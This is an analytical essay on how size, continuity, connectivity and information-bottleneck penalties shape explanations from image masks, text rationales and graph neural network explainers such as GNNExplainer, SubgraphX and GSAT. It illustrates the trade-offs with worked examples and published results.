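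The gap calculation may explain why the share of paragraphs kept jumped to 49%. The size term has a weight of 0.1, so in a 25-paragraph case each paragraph beyond the target adds 0.004 to the combined penalty. Closing a gap removes two of the 24 possible transitions, which subtracts about 0.008 at the larger continuity weight and 0.0008 at the smaller one. Filling a gap of one or two paragraphs therefore lowers the combined penalty at the larger weight, while filling any gap raises it at the smaller. Starting from a random 30% of paragraphs, filling the one- and two-paragraph gaps would raise the share to about 45%. R-precision depends on the paragraphs the model is most confident about, so this filler alone would not necessarily lower it. The continuity penalty seems to have made the model's ranking worse as well.

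Chalkidis and colleagues left the continuity term out of their remaining experiments. That was a reasonable choice, but the ablation measured plausibility (agreement with the judges' references) rather than faithfulness. They tested the sufficiency and necessity of the rationales from their main models, but not from the models with a continuity term, so we don't know whether continuity made the rationales less faithful. Even those tests would have been imperfect, because each paragraph's encoding contains some information from the others.

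### Smooth masks and artefacts

On a hard image mask, total variation measures the length of the selected region's boundary. A square $s$ pixels wide has an area of $s^2$ and a boundary of $4s$, so the penalty per pixel is

$$\lambda_1+\frac{4\lambda_2}{s}.$$

The boundary part of the penalty is $2\lambda_2$ per pixel for a square 2 pixels wide, but $0.2\lambda_2$ per pixel for one 20 pixels wide. The penalty therefore favours one large region over several small ones of the same total area, and a small region must contribute more per pixel to be selected.

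Fong and Vedaldi instead raise each difference between neighbouring mask values to a power, usually 3. Along a line of pixels, a mask that jumps from 0 to 1 in one step adds 1 to their penalty, while one that rises in ten steps of 0.1 adds only 0.01. With plain absolute differences, both would add 1. The power of 3 therefore favours masks that fade out gradually, and a small region has little room for a gradual fade. Fong and Vedaldi also learn the mask on a grid of 28 by 28 cells and enlarge it eightfold, so it cannot contain much fine detail even without the penalty.

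Fong and Vedaldi noticed that their method did not highlight very small objects and attributed this to the L1 and total-variation penalties. The boundary calculation supports that explanation, although they did not test it by changing the penalty weights. In a "pointing game", which checks whether the strongest point of a heatmap lies on the named object, their method succeeded in 37.5% of trials on COCO photographs, compared with 51.0% for the best method. A miss is not always an error in the explanation, because a classifier may recognise a small object from its surroundings.

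The main argument for smooth masks is that they block artefacts, such as the patterns that Fong and Vedaldi's optimisation drew in the sky and along the rim of a cup. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes the total-variation term, the coarse grid and small random shifts of the image as ways to prevent adversarial solutions. The argument concerns faithfulness, because a mask that adds a misleading pattern shows how the network responds to that pattern, which may have nothing to do with how it classified the original photograph.

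It is less clear that the continuity penalty prevents the artefacts. Fong and Vedaldi blame an objective without smoothing, but the settings they list for the sky example include a total-variation weight of 0.01, the same as in their standard method. The settings differ in that the mask replaced pixels with a constant colour instead of blurring them, and lowered the scores of the top five predicted classes instead of one target class. If the listed settings are right, the penalty was not enough to prevent the artefact. The blur may also help prevent artefacts in the standard method, since Fong and Vedaldi say it creates them less easily than a constant colour does.

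They checked whether their finished masks relied on artefacts. They smoothed the masks further, turned them into hard masks, and used them to delete regions of 5,000 images with blur, noise and a constant colour. The class score fell quickly with all three, which suggests that the masks covered regions that mattered to the network and did not depend on one kind of deletion. The test did not include masks learned without a continuity penalty.

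A smooth mask can miss the reason for a prediction when that reason is a fine pattern. In an adversarial attack, for example, someone adds faint noise across an image to change its predicted label. A smooth mask cannot separate this noise from the picture underneath, but it can help reveal that something is wrong. Fong and Vedaldi found that the masks for attacked images looked abnormal, and a classifier trained on the masks could distinguish attacked images from clean ones with 93.6% accuracy.

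Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, object to the earlier method for a different reason. It adds a class score, an area and a measure of smoothness, which have no common unit, so different weights give different masks and there is no clear way to compare them. Their replacement fixes the mask's area and looks for the smooth mask of that size with the highest class score. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), fixing the area avoids sensitivity to the size weight.

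To make the mask smooth, Fong and colleagues start from a coarse mask $\bar m$ and compute

$$m(u)=\max_v\;k(u-v)\,\bar m(v),$$

where the kernel $k$ is 1 at its centre and falls off with distance. Each selected point becomes a disc with a soft edge, and the mask can never change more steeply than the kernel does. Under a total-variation penalty, strong enough evidence can still justify a jagged mask. Here, no amount of evidence can. But the discs can be anywhere in the image, and two distant regions cost no more than one region of the same total area. This makes the method stricter about fine detail and more lenient about scattered evidence.

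The method repeats the search for several mask areas and reports the smallest one at which the masked image scores at least as high as the original. Fong and colleagues conclude that no smaller mask would reach that score, but this can hold only for equally smooth masks. If a classifier needed only twenty scattered pixels, the explanation would show twenty discs, and the reported area would overstate how much of the image it needed.

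### Subgraphs in one piece

*On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) presents SubgraphX, a graph method that allows only connected explanations. SubgraphX starts from the whole graph and removes one node at a time. If a removal splits the graph, it keeps only the largest piece. A tree search tries different sequences of removals and returns more often to the promising ones. It scores each subgraph by its Shapley value, the average change in the prediction when the subgraph joins various sets of nearby nodes.

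Yuan and colleagues require connected subgraphs because, they say, disconnected nodes are hard to understand. But this requirement may exclude part of what the model relies on. Suppose a GNN relies on two NO₂ groups attached to opposite corners of a six-carbon ring. A connected subgraph containing both groups needs their six atoms and at least four ring atoms, so with a limit of nine atoms, SubgraphX has to leave out part of one group. The text penalty allows an isolated word if its benefit is large enough, but SubgraphX excludes a disconnected group regardless of its benefit.

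Two studies of mutagenic molecules reach different conclusions about which parts are the right answer. Yuan and colleagues count SubgraphX's selection of carbon rings as a success. Luo and colleagues point out that carbon rings are common in both classes and so do not help to tell them apart. They count it as a success that PGExplainer found both NO₂ groups in one molecule, a pair that SubgraphX could select only along with the atoms between them. The studies used different GNNs and datasets, so both explanations may be accurate. In both studies, the examples were judged by what chemists would expect, again a test of plausibility.

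Yuan and colleagues also measured necessity, the drop in predicted probability when the selected subgraph is removed. On 50 molecules from another dataset, the drop was 0.55 for SubgraphX, 0.19 for GNNExplainer and 0.18 for PGExplainer. Besides requiring connected subgraphs, SubgraphX uses a different scoring method and search from the other two. Yuan and colleagues did not test a version that allowed disconnected subgraphs, so the advantage may come entirely from scoring with Shapley values.

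The effect of a connectivity constraint also depends on how the graph defines neighbours. One of SubgraphX's datasets represents sentences as graphs whose edges are grammatical relations. There, "not" would normally have a direct edge to "good" however many words separate them in the sentence, so a connected explanation could include both without the words in between.

A connected subgraph can still be long and thin. RG-Explainer, which *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes, grows a connected subgraph from a starting point and also favours compact ones, by penalising the longest distance between any two nodes. Luo and colleagues propose an optional term for PGExplainer that encourages connection without requiring it, by comparing every pair of edges that share a node. If the edges have mask values $a$ and $b$, the term is

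$$-\big[(1-a)\log(1-b)+a\log b\big].$$

The penalty for two neighbouring edges is about 2.08 when one value is 0.9 and the other is 0.1, and 0.33 when both are 0.9. Luo and colleagues call this a connectivity constraint, but it is a continuity penalty, because two distant groups of edges can both be selected and each adds to the penalty only where it borders unselected edges. The penalty is also 0.69 when both values are 0.5, so it penalises intermediate values even when they match. *GNNInterpreter* (2022), which generates typical graphs for a class instead of explaining single predictions, avoids this by using a measure that is zero whenever the two values match.

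Luo and colleagues left the term out of their main experiments. To illustrate its effect, they added random edges to the synthetic house graphs and explained one prediction with different weights on the term. With the term, PGExplainer tended to return a connected subgraph. Without it, PGExplainer also selected edges elsewhere in the noisy graph, though these too belonged to house motifs. This single example shows that the term can produce connected explanations, but not that they are more accurate.

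### Do disconnected subgraphs miss interactions?

In *GISExplainer*, Xian, Liu and colleagues (2024) make the stronger claim that disconnected explanations are unfaithful. They argue that edges work together in groups, so choosing the highest-scoring edges one by one ignores these interactions. They add that a disconnected explanation contradicts the way a GNN passes messages from node to node.

The point about messages holds for classifying single nodes, the task studied, because a distant edge shown alone leaves out part of the route to the target node. It does not hold for classifying whole graphs, where two distant groups of nodes can both affect the result without exchanging messages. One test of GSAT, a method that limits information instead of size, covers this kind of case by using disconnected house motifs.

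Xian and colleagues measure the interaction within a group of edges by treating the group as one player in a game. They take its Shapley value and subtract the values its members have when the other members are absent. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 only if a molecule contains both NH₂ and NO₂, and consider just those two groups. They are worth 1 together and nothing separately, so their interaction is 1. "Awful" and "dreadful" in the restaurant review would have an interaction of −1, because each is enough alone. GISExplainer adds up the absolute values, so it counts both positive and negative interactions.

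Neither example depends on the parts being adjacent, but to save time, GISExplainer sets the interaction of any disconnected group to zero. In the molecule, it would register the interaction between NH₂ and NO₂ only in larger groups that also include a path between them. Because the method assumes that disconnected groups have no interaction, it cannot be used to test whether connected groups interact more.

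Xian and colleagues ran their method with and without this shortcut. On one synthetic dataset, the shortcut cut the average running time from 4,349 seconds to 502. They compared only the running times, although comparing the explanations would have shown whether the discarded interactions mattered.

Their main results do not isolate the effect of connectivity either. On the synthetic house graphs, with a two-layer GNN, removing GISExplainer's selection lowered the model's confidence by 84.8 points on average, and the selection left out 85.8% of the available edges. Gem, which does not guarantee connected explanations, achieved a drop of 82.7 points while leaving out 51.7% of the edges. SubgraphX, which does guarantee them, selected more edges than Gem, leaving out 42.4%, but its drop was 64.0 points. These averages cover only 20 nodes, but they suggest that how a method scores edges can matter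 more than whether it keeps the selected edges connected.

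## What is lost when a yes-or-no choice becomes a soft mask?

Size and continuity penalties rank the possible selections, but a method still has to find a good one. A graph with $n$ edges has $2^n$ subsets of edges, since each edge is either in or out. Molecules in the mutagenicity dataset have about 31 edges on average, and a graph of that size has about two billion subsets. In *RelEx*, Zhang, Defazio and Ramesh (2020) cite the number of subsets as their reason for learning a mask instead of trying them all. Gradient descent requires values that can change a little at a time, so the mask has to be soft. This is still the usual approach, and *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) describes GNN explanation as optimising a soft edge mask.

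A mask value of 0.6 can mean two things, and the difference affects what the optimisation rewards. In GNNExplainer, a message passes along the edge at 60% strength. In *A Model-Agnostic Graph Neural Network for Integrating Local and Global Information* (2023), the subgraph is random, and 0.6 would be the probability that it includes the edge.

### From scores to a selection

The simplest device is a sigmoid. The method learns an unrestricted score $w_i$ for each edge and sets $m_i=\sigma(w_i)=1/(1+e^{-w_i})$, which lies between 0 and 1 but never reaches either end. To push the values outwards, many methods add an entropy term,

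$$\beta\sum_i\big[-m_i\log m_i-(1-m_i)\log(1-m_i)\big],$$

which is zero when every value is 0 or 1 and largest when every value is 0.5.

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, use the full procedure. For edges, their method looks for a mask that gives the predicted class a high probability on the masked graph and a low probability on the complement. Each edge in the complement has weight $1-m_i$ plus random noise. The method adds an L1 penalty and the entropy term, starts from random values, and follows the gradient. It then keeps either the $k$ highest-scoring edges or every edge above a threshold.

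Other methods add randomness during the optimisation. Gumbel-softmax sampling, in its yes-or-no form, draws a number $u_i$ evenly from between 0 and 1 and computes

$$m_i=\sigma\!\left(\frac{w_i+\log u_i-\log(1-u_i)}{T}\right).$$

The temperature $T$ controls how close the samples are to 0 or 1. For an undecided edge, with $w_i=0$, 80% of samples fall between 0.1 and 0.9 at $T=1$, but only 11% do at $T=0.1$. Lowering the temperature therefore brings the mask closer to a yes-or-no choice, but it also makes the gradients more erratic. PGExplainer samples its masks this way, and *A Survey of Trustworthy Graph Learning* (2022) points out that these masks are still soft. A "straight-through" version rounds each sample to 0 or 1 before running the model, then computes the gradient as if it had not rounded.

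GraphMask uses hard-concrete sampling, which stretches the samples from the range 0 to 1 to a slightly wider one, such as −0.1 to 1.1, then clips them back. With that range and $T=2/3$, an undecided edge gets exactly 0 about 17% of the time and exactly 1 equally often. The chance of a nonzero value changes smoothly with $w_i$, so gradient descent can minimise an L0 penalty based on that chance, which it could not do with a plain count of edges.

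Zhang and colleagues tried a sigmoid mask and a Gumbel-softmax mask in the same explainer on synthetic trees with planted grids. They scored each mask by how well it ranked the planted edges above the others, with 0.5 being the score for guessing. The sigmoid mask scored 0.547 and the Gumbel-softmax mask 0.587, so sampling helped a little, but neither mask found the grids reliably.

Sampling can also create a mismatch between training and prediction in self-explaining GNNs. According to *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026), most of them sample discrete subgraphs during training but use a fixed soft mask for prediction. The classifier then receives edges with fractional weights, which were rare or absent in training.

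### Three edges and a total of two

Suppose a graph has three edges and the prediction holds whenever their mask values sum to at least 2. Any two edges are then enough. As with the ten small features, an L1 penalty leaves a tie, here among all masks with a total of exactly 2. Two of them are:

| Mask | L1 cost | Entropy | Edges kept at a cut-off of 0.5 | Edges kept at a cut-off of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
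| (2/3, 2/3, 2/3) | 2 | 1.91 | all three | none |
| (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 | the first two | the first two |

Both masks preserve the prediction, but thresholding the even one at 0.5 keeps one more edge than necessary, and thresholding it at 0.7 no longer preserves the prediction.

Any positive weight on the entropy term gives a pair a lower loss than the even mask. But all three pairs have zero entropy, so the starting values determine which one the search reaches. If the search moves among masks that sum to 2, a start at (0.7, 0.7, 0.6) ends at the first two edges, and a start at (0.6, 0.7, 0.7) ends at the last two. From exactly (2/3, 2/3, 2/3), the search does not move, because the entropy term has the same gradient for all three edges. Random initialisation keeps the search from getting stuck there, but the pair in the explanation then depends on the random seed, even though the model treats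 the three edges identically.

Reading the mask values as probabilities also favours a pair. If each edge is present independently with probability 2/3, at least two are present with probability only 20/27, or about 74%. The mask (1, 1, 0) preserves the prediction every time. Sampling therefore penalises the even mask without needing an entropy term, but it doesn't favour one pair over another. Independent probabilities also can't express that any two edges are enough.

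### Half an edge

In that example, the even mask at least highlights edges that matter. But a soft mask can also preserve a prediction that no smaller set of whole edges would preserve. Suppose a model outputs "yes" when its total signal is between 0.5 and 1.5. One edge contributes 2 and another contributes −1, so the whole graph totals 1 and the output is "yes". Either edge alone gives "no", as does an empty graph, so only the whole graph preserves the output. The soft mask (0.5, 0) also gives a total of 1, with a quarter of the L1 norm of the full mask (1, 1). But it omits the second edge, which is needed for the "yes" in the original graph, and rounding it up to (1, 0) changes the output to "no".

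A soft mask can give an edge a weight of one half, but nothing in training determines how a model should respond to that. A chemical bond in the training data is either present or absent, so a GNN that classifies such molecules correctly may respond to a half-strength bond in any way. Image masks have a milder version of this problem, since photographs do contain blur, but seldom a sharp truck with one half-blurred patch. Hard masks can also create unfamiliar inputs, because deleting half the bonds in a molecule can leave fragments unlike anything in the training data, but the result is still a graph of the kind the model takes as input.

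In their survey of GNN explainers, Yuan and colleagues call this the "introduced evidence" problem. They say an entropy term does not solve it, because the final mask is still soft, but that near-discrete sampling largely alleviates it.

Soft removal can also leave information behind, so a low mask value does not guarantee that the model has stopped using an edge. *GInX-Eval* (2023) used a reference explanation to rank the edges in a set of molecules, removed 90% of them, and fine-tuned the GNN on what remained. Accuracy fell by 28% when the edges were deleted, but by only 10% when they stayed in the graph with a weight of zero. A network might still use a zero-weight edge when it counts a node's neighbours, for instance.

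### What the cut-off changes

Funke, Khosla and colleagues (2021), in *ZORRO*, tested the same explanations with and without a cut-off. They used citation networks, in which each node is a scientific paper, its features describe the words in it, and a GNN predicts its topic. For 300 papers per network, they checked how often the explanation alone gave the original prediction, with everything outside it set to zero. These are the results for one common GNN design:

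| Form of the mask | GNNExplainer, PubMed network | GNNExplainer, Cora network | Gradient scores, Cora network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 60% | 89% | 26% |
| Top 50% of entries | 84% | 89% | 96% |
| Top 30% of entries | 66% | 80% | 91% |
| Entries above 0.01 after rescaling | 95% | 98% | 97% |

On PubMed, GNNExplainer looks poor or excellent depending on whether the last step keeps the soft mask or applies one of three cut-offs. Some of the gap between the soft mask and the cut-off versions may arise because Funke and colleagues converted GNNExplainer's edge values into node values by splitting each one between the edge's two ends. The differences between the three cut-offs are harder to explain this way.

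The 95% is less impressive than it looks because GNNExplainer's values formed a bell curve instead of gathering near 0 and 1, so a cut-off of 0.01 kept almost the entire input. The feature masks were even flatter, with an average entropy of 7.27 on Cora. To two decimal places, that is the maximum possible for 1,433 features, which means the values were nearly equal. The top 30% of such a mask depends on tiny differences. GNNExplainer's entropy term is supposed to push values towards 0 and 1. It may have failed because its gradient is zero at 0.5 and small nearby, so a mask that starts in the middle may stay there.

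The gradient scores had the opposite problem. Used as a soft mask, they preserved only slightly more predictions than the 22% preserved by an empty explanation, probably because multiplying the features by such small numbers almost erased them. Keeping the top 30% restored about 430 features to full strength and raised the figure to 91%. Without a random selection of the same size for comparison, it is unclear how much of that increase came from choosing the right features.

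Zhang and colleagues had the same difficulty with thresholds, because the learned values could be too close together to separate and choosing a threshold could require knowing the right answer in advance. *BAGEL* (2022) avoided that by cutting each mask at its own mean. On Cora, with the same GNN design, this left GNNExplainer with 108 elements, which included all of the correct ones, but only 11% of its selection was correct. Funke and colleagues' method, which produces a hard mask directly, selected 45 elements, of which 19% were correct, and found 80% of the correct ones. With a different GNN design, the soft mask did better after the cut. GNNExplainer found all the correct elements and the hard-mask method found 45% of them, while 26% of each method's selection was correct.

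### When graded influence is real

Fractional mask values are less artificial if the model also uses fractions. Graph attention networks multiply each incoming message by a learned weight, and the weights on a node's incoming messages sum to 1. A node might take 35% of its input from one neighbour and 25% from another, but a hard mask can only include or exclude each neighbour.

In *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kailas, Jain and Ravichandar (2025) studied networks of this kind that controlled teams of three, four or five simulated robots. Depending on the task, the robots had to reach assigned positions without sensing one another, pass through a gap in a wall and re-form on the other side, or find a hidden landmark together. Every robot could send messages to every other, and the explanation had to show which messages mattered. Kailas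 and colleagues ran 50 episodes for each of the nine combinations of task and team size and compared three explainers. GraphMask gives a hard mask, GNNExplainer gives a soft one, and AttentionExplainer reports the network's attention weights.

Kailas and colleagues use one measure that combines necessity and sufficiency, and GraphMask tended to score lowest on it and GNNExplainer highest. GraphMask also tended to be worst on a second measure, which compares the network's output on the explanation alone with its original output. AttentionExplainer was slightly ahead of GNNExplainer on this second measure in five of the nine settings and slightly behind in four. Kailas and colleagues plot these scores but don't tabulate them, so it is hard to say how far behind GraphMask was.

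They attribute GNNExplainer's better scores to GraphMask's hard mask, which cannot represent influence spread unevenly over several teammates. That is plausible, but they did not test it by rounding GNNExplainer's masks to 0 or 1, and the two methods differ in other ways. The measures may also favour soft masks, because they score each mask on the fractional graph it describes, the kind of graph GNNExplainer optimises. GraphMask did far better than GNNExplainer in the star-graph test by Schlichtkrull and colleagues, where every relevant edge counted in full.

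Kailas and colleagues also retrained the networks with a penalty on the entropy of the attention weights, so that each robot would concentrate on fewer teammates. This should have helped GraphMask if graded influence was its problem, and it did in part. When the networks ran on GraphMask's explanation alone, their output was consistently closer to the original than before. But removing the explanation now changed the robots' actions less, so GraphMask's score on the combined measure barely changed. AttentionExplainer improved most and became the best of the three on both measures. The robots' success rate rose in four settings, fell in three by at most five percentage points, and stayed the same in two.

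The theoretical argument for the penalty is weaker than these results. The claim is that lower attention entropy increases the distance between the explanation and its complement, measured as $\sum_{i,j}|2\alpha_{ij}-1|$, where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight robot $i$ gives to robot $j$. But in a team of $N$, each robot contributes exactly $N-2$ to that sum as long as none of its weights exceeds one half. For example, a robot that narrows its attention from five equal weights to two cuts its entropy by more than half without changing the distance.

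### Selecting without fractions

Funke and colleagues' method, Zorro, builds a hard mask one element at a time. It scores a selection by replacing everything else with random values from the dataset 100 times and counting how often the prediction stays the same. Zorro first ranks each node by this score with all features kept, and each feature with all nodes kept. It selects the best, then tries adding each of the ten highest-ranked remaining nodes and features and keeps the addition that raises the score most. It repeats this step until the score reaches a target such as 85% or 98%.

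The random filling helps the search as well as the scoring. In the three-edge example, if unselected edges are blank, adding the first edge doesn't help because the total is still below 2. If each unselected edge is present half the time, the prediction stays the same 50% of the time with no edges selected, 75% with one and 100% with two. A search that adds one edge at a time can follow these increases, though it still has to pick a pair arbitrarily. Yuan and colleagues warn in their survey that such a search can also get stuck. Funke and colleagues found cases where no single addition raised the score, which is why Zorro falls back on its initial ranking.

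With the 98% target, Zorro's explanations on PubMed typically contained about 13 of the 500 features and four or five nodes. They preserved 98% of predictions when everything else was set to zero. On a synthetic graph, Zorro's search took about 15 seconds per node, while GNNExplainer took 0.3 seconds and SubgraphX took well over an hour. On a denser network of Amazon products, with an attention-based GNN, the results depended on which values replaced the unselected parts. Zorro's selections preserved 98% of predictions with random values but only 47% with zeros. GNNExplainer's soft masks preserved 58% with random values and 75% with zeros.

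Another option is to build exact zeros into the model. In text classifiers with attention, the usual softmax function gives every word a positive weight, so an explanation needs a cut-off. In *The Explanation Game*, Treviso and Martins (2020) replaced softmax with sparsemax, which subtracts a common amount from all the scores and sets any negative results to zero, choosing the amount so that the weights sum to 1. For three words with scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1, softmax gives weights of 0.45, 0.37 and 0.18, while sparsemax gives 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The explanation consists of every word with a nonzero weight. These weights are still graded, but the classifier was trained with weights of this kind.

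Replacing softmax with sparsemax barely reduced accuracy. On IMDB film reviews, the classifier was right 91.5% of the time with sparsemax and 91.8% with softmax, compared with 87.0% for the hard word selection of Lei and colleagues. The average number of words selected ranged from 2.6 on short film-review sentences to 24 on Yelp reviews, without anyone setting $k$.

Treviso and Martins describe these explanations as more faithful by construction, but this is true only of the attention step. The network's representation of each word can include information from the surrounding words, as with the paragraphs in the human-rights cases. A "not" with zero attention can therefore still change the prediction by changing how the network represents "good".

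## Can limiting information replace limiting size?

In *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, Miao, Liu and Li (2022) argue that size limits work poorly for graphs. Their example is whether a molecule dissolves in water. The groups that make it soluble, such as OH and NH₂, are all small. Those that make it insoluble range from a single chlorine atom to C₁₀H₉, and one molecule can have several relevant groups in different places. No single size limit fits all of these, and a connectivity constraint would exclude scattered groups.

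Graph Stochastic Attention (GSAT) limits how much information passes from the graph to the prediction, instead of limiting the explanation's size. According to the paper that introduced it, this removes "sparsity, continuity or other potentially biased assumptions" without loss of performance. GSAT is a self-explaining GNN, in which the part that scores the edges and the part that predicts the label train together.

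### What an information limit measures

GSAT's objective is an information bottleneck, which rewards a selection for what it reveals about the label and penalises it for what it reveals about the whole graph:

$$\max_{G_S}\; I(G_S;Y)-\beta\, I(G_S;G).$$

Here $G$ is the graph, $G_S$ the selected subgraph, $Y$ the label and $I$ the same mutual information that L2X uses. L2X caps the number of features, but nothing in this formula counts edges. The penalised term is a difference between two entropies:

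$$I(G_S;G)=H(G_S)-H(G_S\mid G).$$

A method can lower the mutual information $I(G;G_S)$ between a graph and its selected subgraph by making the selected subgraphs less varied across the dataset, which lowers $H(G_S)$, or by making the selection from each graph more random, which raises $H(G_S\mid G)$.

An earlier bottleneck method, IB-subgraph, can use only the first option. It always selects the same subgraph from a given graph, so $H(G_S\mid G)$ is zero. Miao and colleagues point out that this favours small selections, because there are fewer small graphs than large ones. On ten numbered nodes, for example, there are about 1.4 million graphs with five edges or fewer. A selection from these has an entropy of at most 20.4 bits, compared with 45 bits for graphs of any size. The preference for small selections is only a tendency, since a large piece shared by every selection would add no entropy.

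IB-subgraph is also slow to train. The survey *Graph Learning* (2025) says its training uses an inner loop that estimates $I(G_S;G)$ and an outer loop that optimises the whole objective. On one molecule dataset, Miao and colleagues needed about 150 hours to train it for 100 epochs, compared with about 15 minutes for GSAT.

### Dropping edges at random

GSAT makes the selection random. A GNN first computes a vector for each node. For each edge, a small network takes the vectors of the two endpoints and outputs a probability $p$. GSAT keeps the edge with that probability, using Gumbel-softmax sampling. The same GNN then predicts the label from the sampled graph.

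The exact value of $I(G_S;G)$ is intractable, so GSAT minimises an upper bound on it. The bound compares the edge probabilities with a reference in which every edge is present with the same probability $r$. The comparison is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\beta\sum_{e}\Big[p_e\log\frac{p_e}{r}+(1-p_e)\log\frac{1-p_e}{1-r}\Big].$$

The designer chooses the keep-rate $r$. Miao and colleagues start training at 0.9 and lower $r$ in steps to 0.7 by default, or to 0.5 for two of their datasets. The table gives the unweighted penalty on one edge.

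| Probability of keeping the edge | L1 | KL with $r=0.7$ | KL with $r=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.20 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.79 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.36 | 2.30 |

With $r=0.7$, the KL term penalizes always dropping an edge more than three times as much as always keeping it, whereas a size penalty is zero for a dropped edge. With $r=0.1$, the KL term behaves much like a size penalty.

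GSAT raises an edge's probability of being kept above 0.7 only if randomly dropping the edge harms the prediction. Suppose a five-edge cycle determines the label. If GSAT keeps each edge 70% of the time, the whole cycle survives in only 17% of samples, so raising those five probabilities towards 1 lowers the loss. Raising the probability of an irrelevant edge doesn't lower the loss, so it stays near 0.7. The explanation therefore consists of the edges with probabilities near 1.

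Size still matters in practice. Miao and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1 divided by the number of edges, so in a graph with 70 edges, raising one edge's probability from 0.7 to 1 adds a penalty of about 0.0051. That is almost the same as GNNExplainer's penalty of 0.005 for raising an edge from 0 to 1. They also suggest ranking the edges by probability and showing the top ones, with a limit on the number shown if necessary. The limit doesn't affect training, but it determines how much of the explanation a reader sees.

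### GSAT against other explainers

Miao and colleagues scored each method by AUC, the percentage of the time that it ranks a random edge from the known cause above a random edge from elsewhere, so guessing scores 50.

In BA-2Motifs, each random graph contains either a house or a five-node cycle, and this motif determines the graph's class. For the Mutag molecules, the reference explanation is the NO₂ and NH₂ groups. MNIST-75sp turns images of handwritten digits into graphs of small patches, and the reference is the digit, which varies in size. In Spurious-Motif, one of three motifs determines the class, but each motif also tends to appear with a particular type of background graph during training. The share of training graphs with the matching background is $b$, and the test graphs have random backgrounds.

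| Method | BA-2Motifs | Mutag | MNIST-75sp | Spurious-Motif, $b=0.5$ | $b=0.7$ | $b=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 67.4 | 62.0 | 59.0 | 62.6 | 62.3 | 58.9 |
| PGExplainer | 84.6 | 60.9 | 69.3 | 69.5 | 72.3 | 72.3 |
| GraphMask | 92.5 | 62.2 | 73.1 | 72.1 | 73.1 | 66.7 |
| IB-subgraph | 86.1 | 91.0 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 62.9 | 47.3 |
| DIR | 82.8 | 64.4 | 32.4 | 78.2 | 77.7 | 49.1 |
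| GSAT | 98.7 | 99.6 | 83.4 | 78.5 | 74.1 | 72.0 |
| GSAT, starting from a trained GNN | 97.4 | 97.8 | 83.7 | 85.6 | 85.6 | 83.6 |

GSAT is well ahead on the first three datasets. On Spurious-Motif, the version trained from scratch does no better than PGExplainer at $b=0.9$ and is behind DIR at $b=0.7$. DIR is another self-explaining GNN, which looks for patterns that still predict the label when the rest of the graph changes. These GSAT results use GIN, a standard GNN design. With a more expressive design, GSAT scored 88.7 at $b=0.9$.

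The last row also shows that finding a planted cause differs from explaining a model. At $b=0.9$, that version had an explanation score of 83.6 but predicted correctly only 39.7% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among three classes. A model this inaccurate probably makes little use of the motif that its explanation ranks so highly.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and GraphMask explain a GNN already trained on whole graphs, whereas GSAT trains its GNN on sampled subgraphs. Miao and colleagues argue that explaining a fixed GNN is inherently worse, because that GNN never learned to predict from subgraphs. On Mutag, PGExplainer and GraphMask found good explanations in the first 5 to 10 epochs, then got worse as their training loss fell. This supports training the explainer and the GNN together, but if joint training helps,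 GSAT's lead may have little to do with how it limits the selection. Joint training also can't be used to explain a GNN that someone wants to keep unchanged.

On Mutag and MNIST-75sp, GSAT scores nodes instead of edges, and multiplies the scores of an edge's two nodes to get the edge's score. Edges that share a node therefore tend to have similar scores, which is a mild continuity assumption.

Miao and colleagues also tested scattered evidence. They attached two or three separate houses to random graphs and used the number of houses as the class. In their example pictures, GSAT picks out the houses accurately and GraphMask does worse, but they report no scores. GraphMask has a size penalty but no connectivity constraint, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of a connectivity constraint. Size penalties also don't always fail at counting, since GraphMask found every relevant edge in the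 star-graph test when trained across graphs.

### Swapping the KL term for L1

Miao and colleagues ran a cleaner test by replacing only GSAT's KL term with an L1 penalty. They used Spurious-Motif at all three levels of $b$, with values of $r$ from 0.1 to 0.9 and L1 weights from 0.00001 to 1. The KL term gave consistently better results, even after they tuned the L1 weight. They plot the results without giving exact scores.

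The best values of $r$ were usually between 0.5 and 0.9. Results were often worse or more variable when $r$ was near zero, where the KL term resembles a size penalty. This also suggests that pushing edges towards zero was harmful.

The reason may lie in training. An L1 penalty pushes every edge towards zero from the start, before the GNN has learned which ones matter, and an edge that rarely appears gives the GNN little chance to learn its value. With $r=0.7$, most of the graph remains visible throughout training. Miao and colleagues did not test this explanation. The reason can't be that L1 excludes large or scattered causes, because the cause in Spurious-Motif is always one small, connected motif.

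GSAT's two parts, random edge sampling and a KL term, were tested separately. At $b=0.9$, the explanation score was 72.0 for the full method and 66.3 without the KL term. Using the probabilities as fixed edge weights instead of sampling lowered the score to 55.3, while removing both parts gave 66.2. The KL term therefore made explanations worse when there was no random sampling. This makes sense because a fixed weight of 0.7 removes no information, since a network can scale the message back up, whereas dropping the edge 30% of the time does remove information.

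### When does the bottleneck find the true cause?

Miao and colleagues also prove that the bottleneck can recover the true cause. Suppose each graph contains a subgraph $G_S^*$ such that $Y=f(G_S^*)+\epsilon$, where $f$ is invertible and the noise $\epsilon$ is independent of the graph. Their theorem states that $G_S^*$ then maximises the bottleneck objective for any $\beta$ from 0 to 1. The proof shows that maximising the objective is the same as minimising

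$$(1-\beta)\,I(G;Y\mid G_S)+\beta\,I(G;G_S\mid Y).$$

Neither term can be negative, so a subgraph that makes both zero is optimal. The first term is zero if the rest of the graph adds no information about the label once the subgraph is known. The second is zero if the graph adds no information about the subgraph once the label is known. In practice, this means the label must determine the subgraph.

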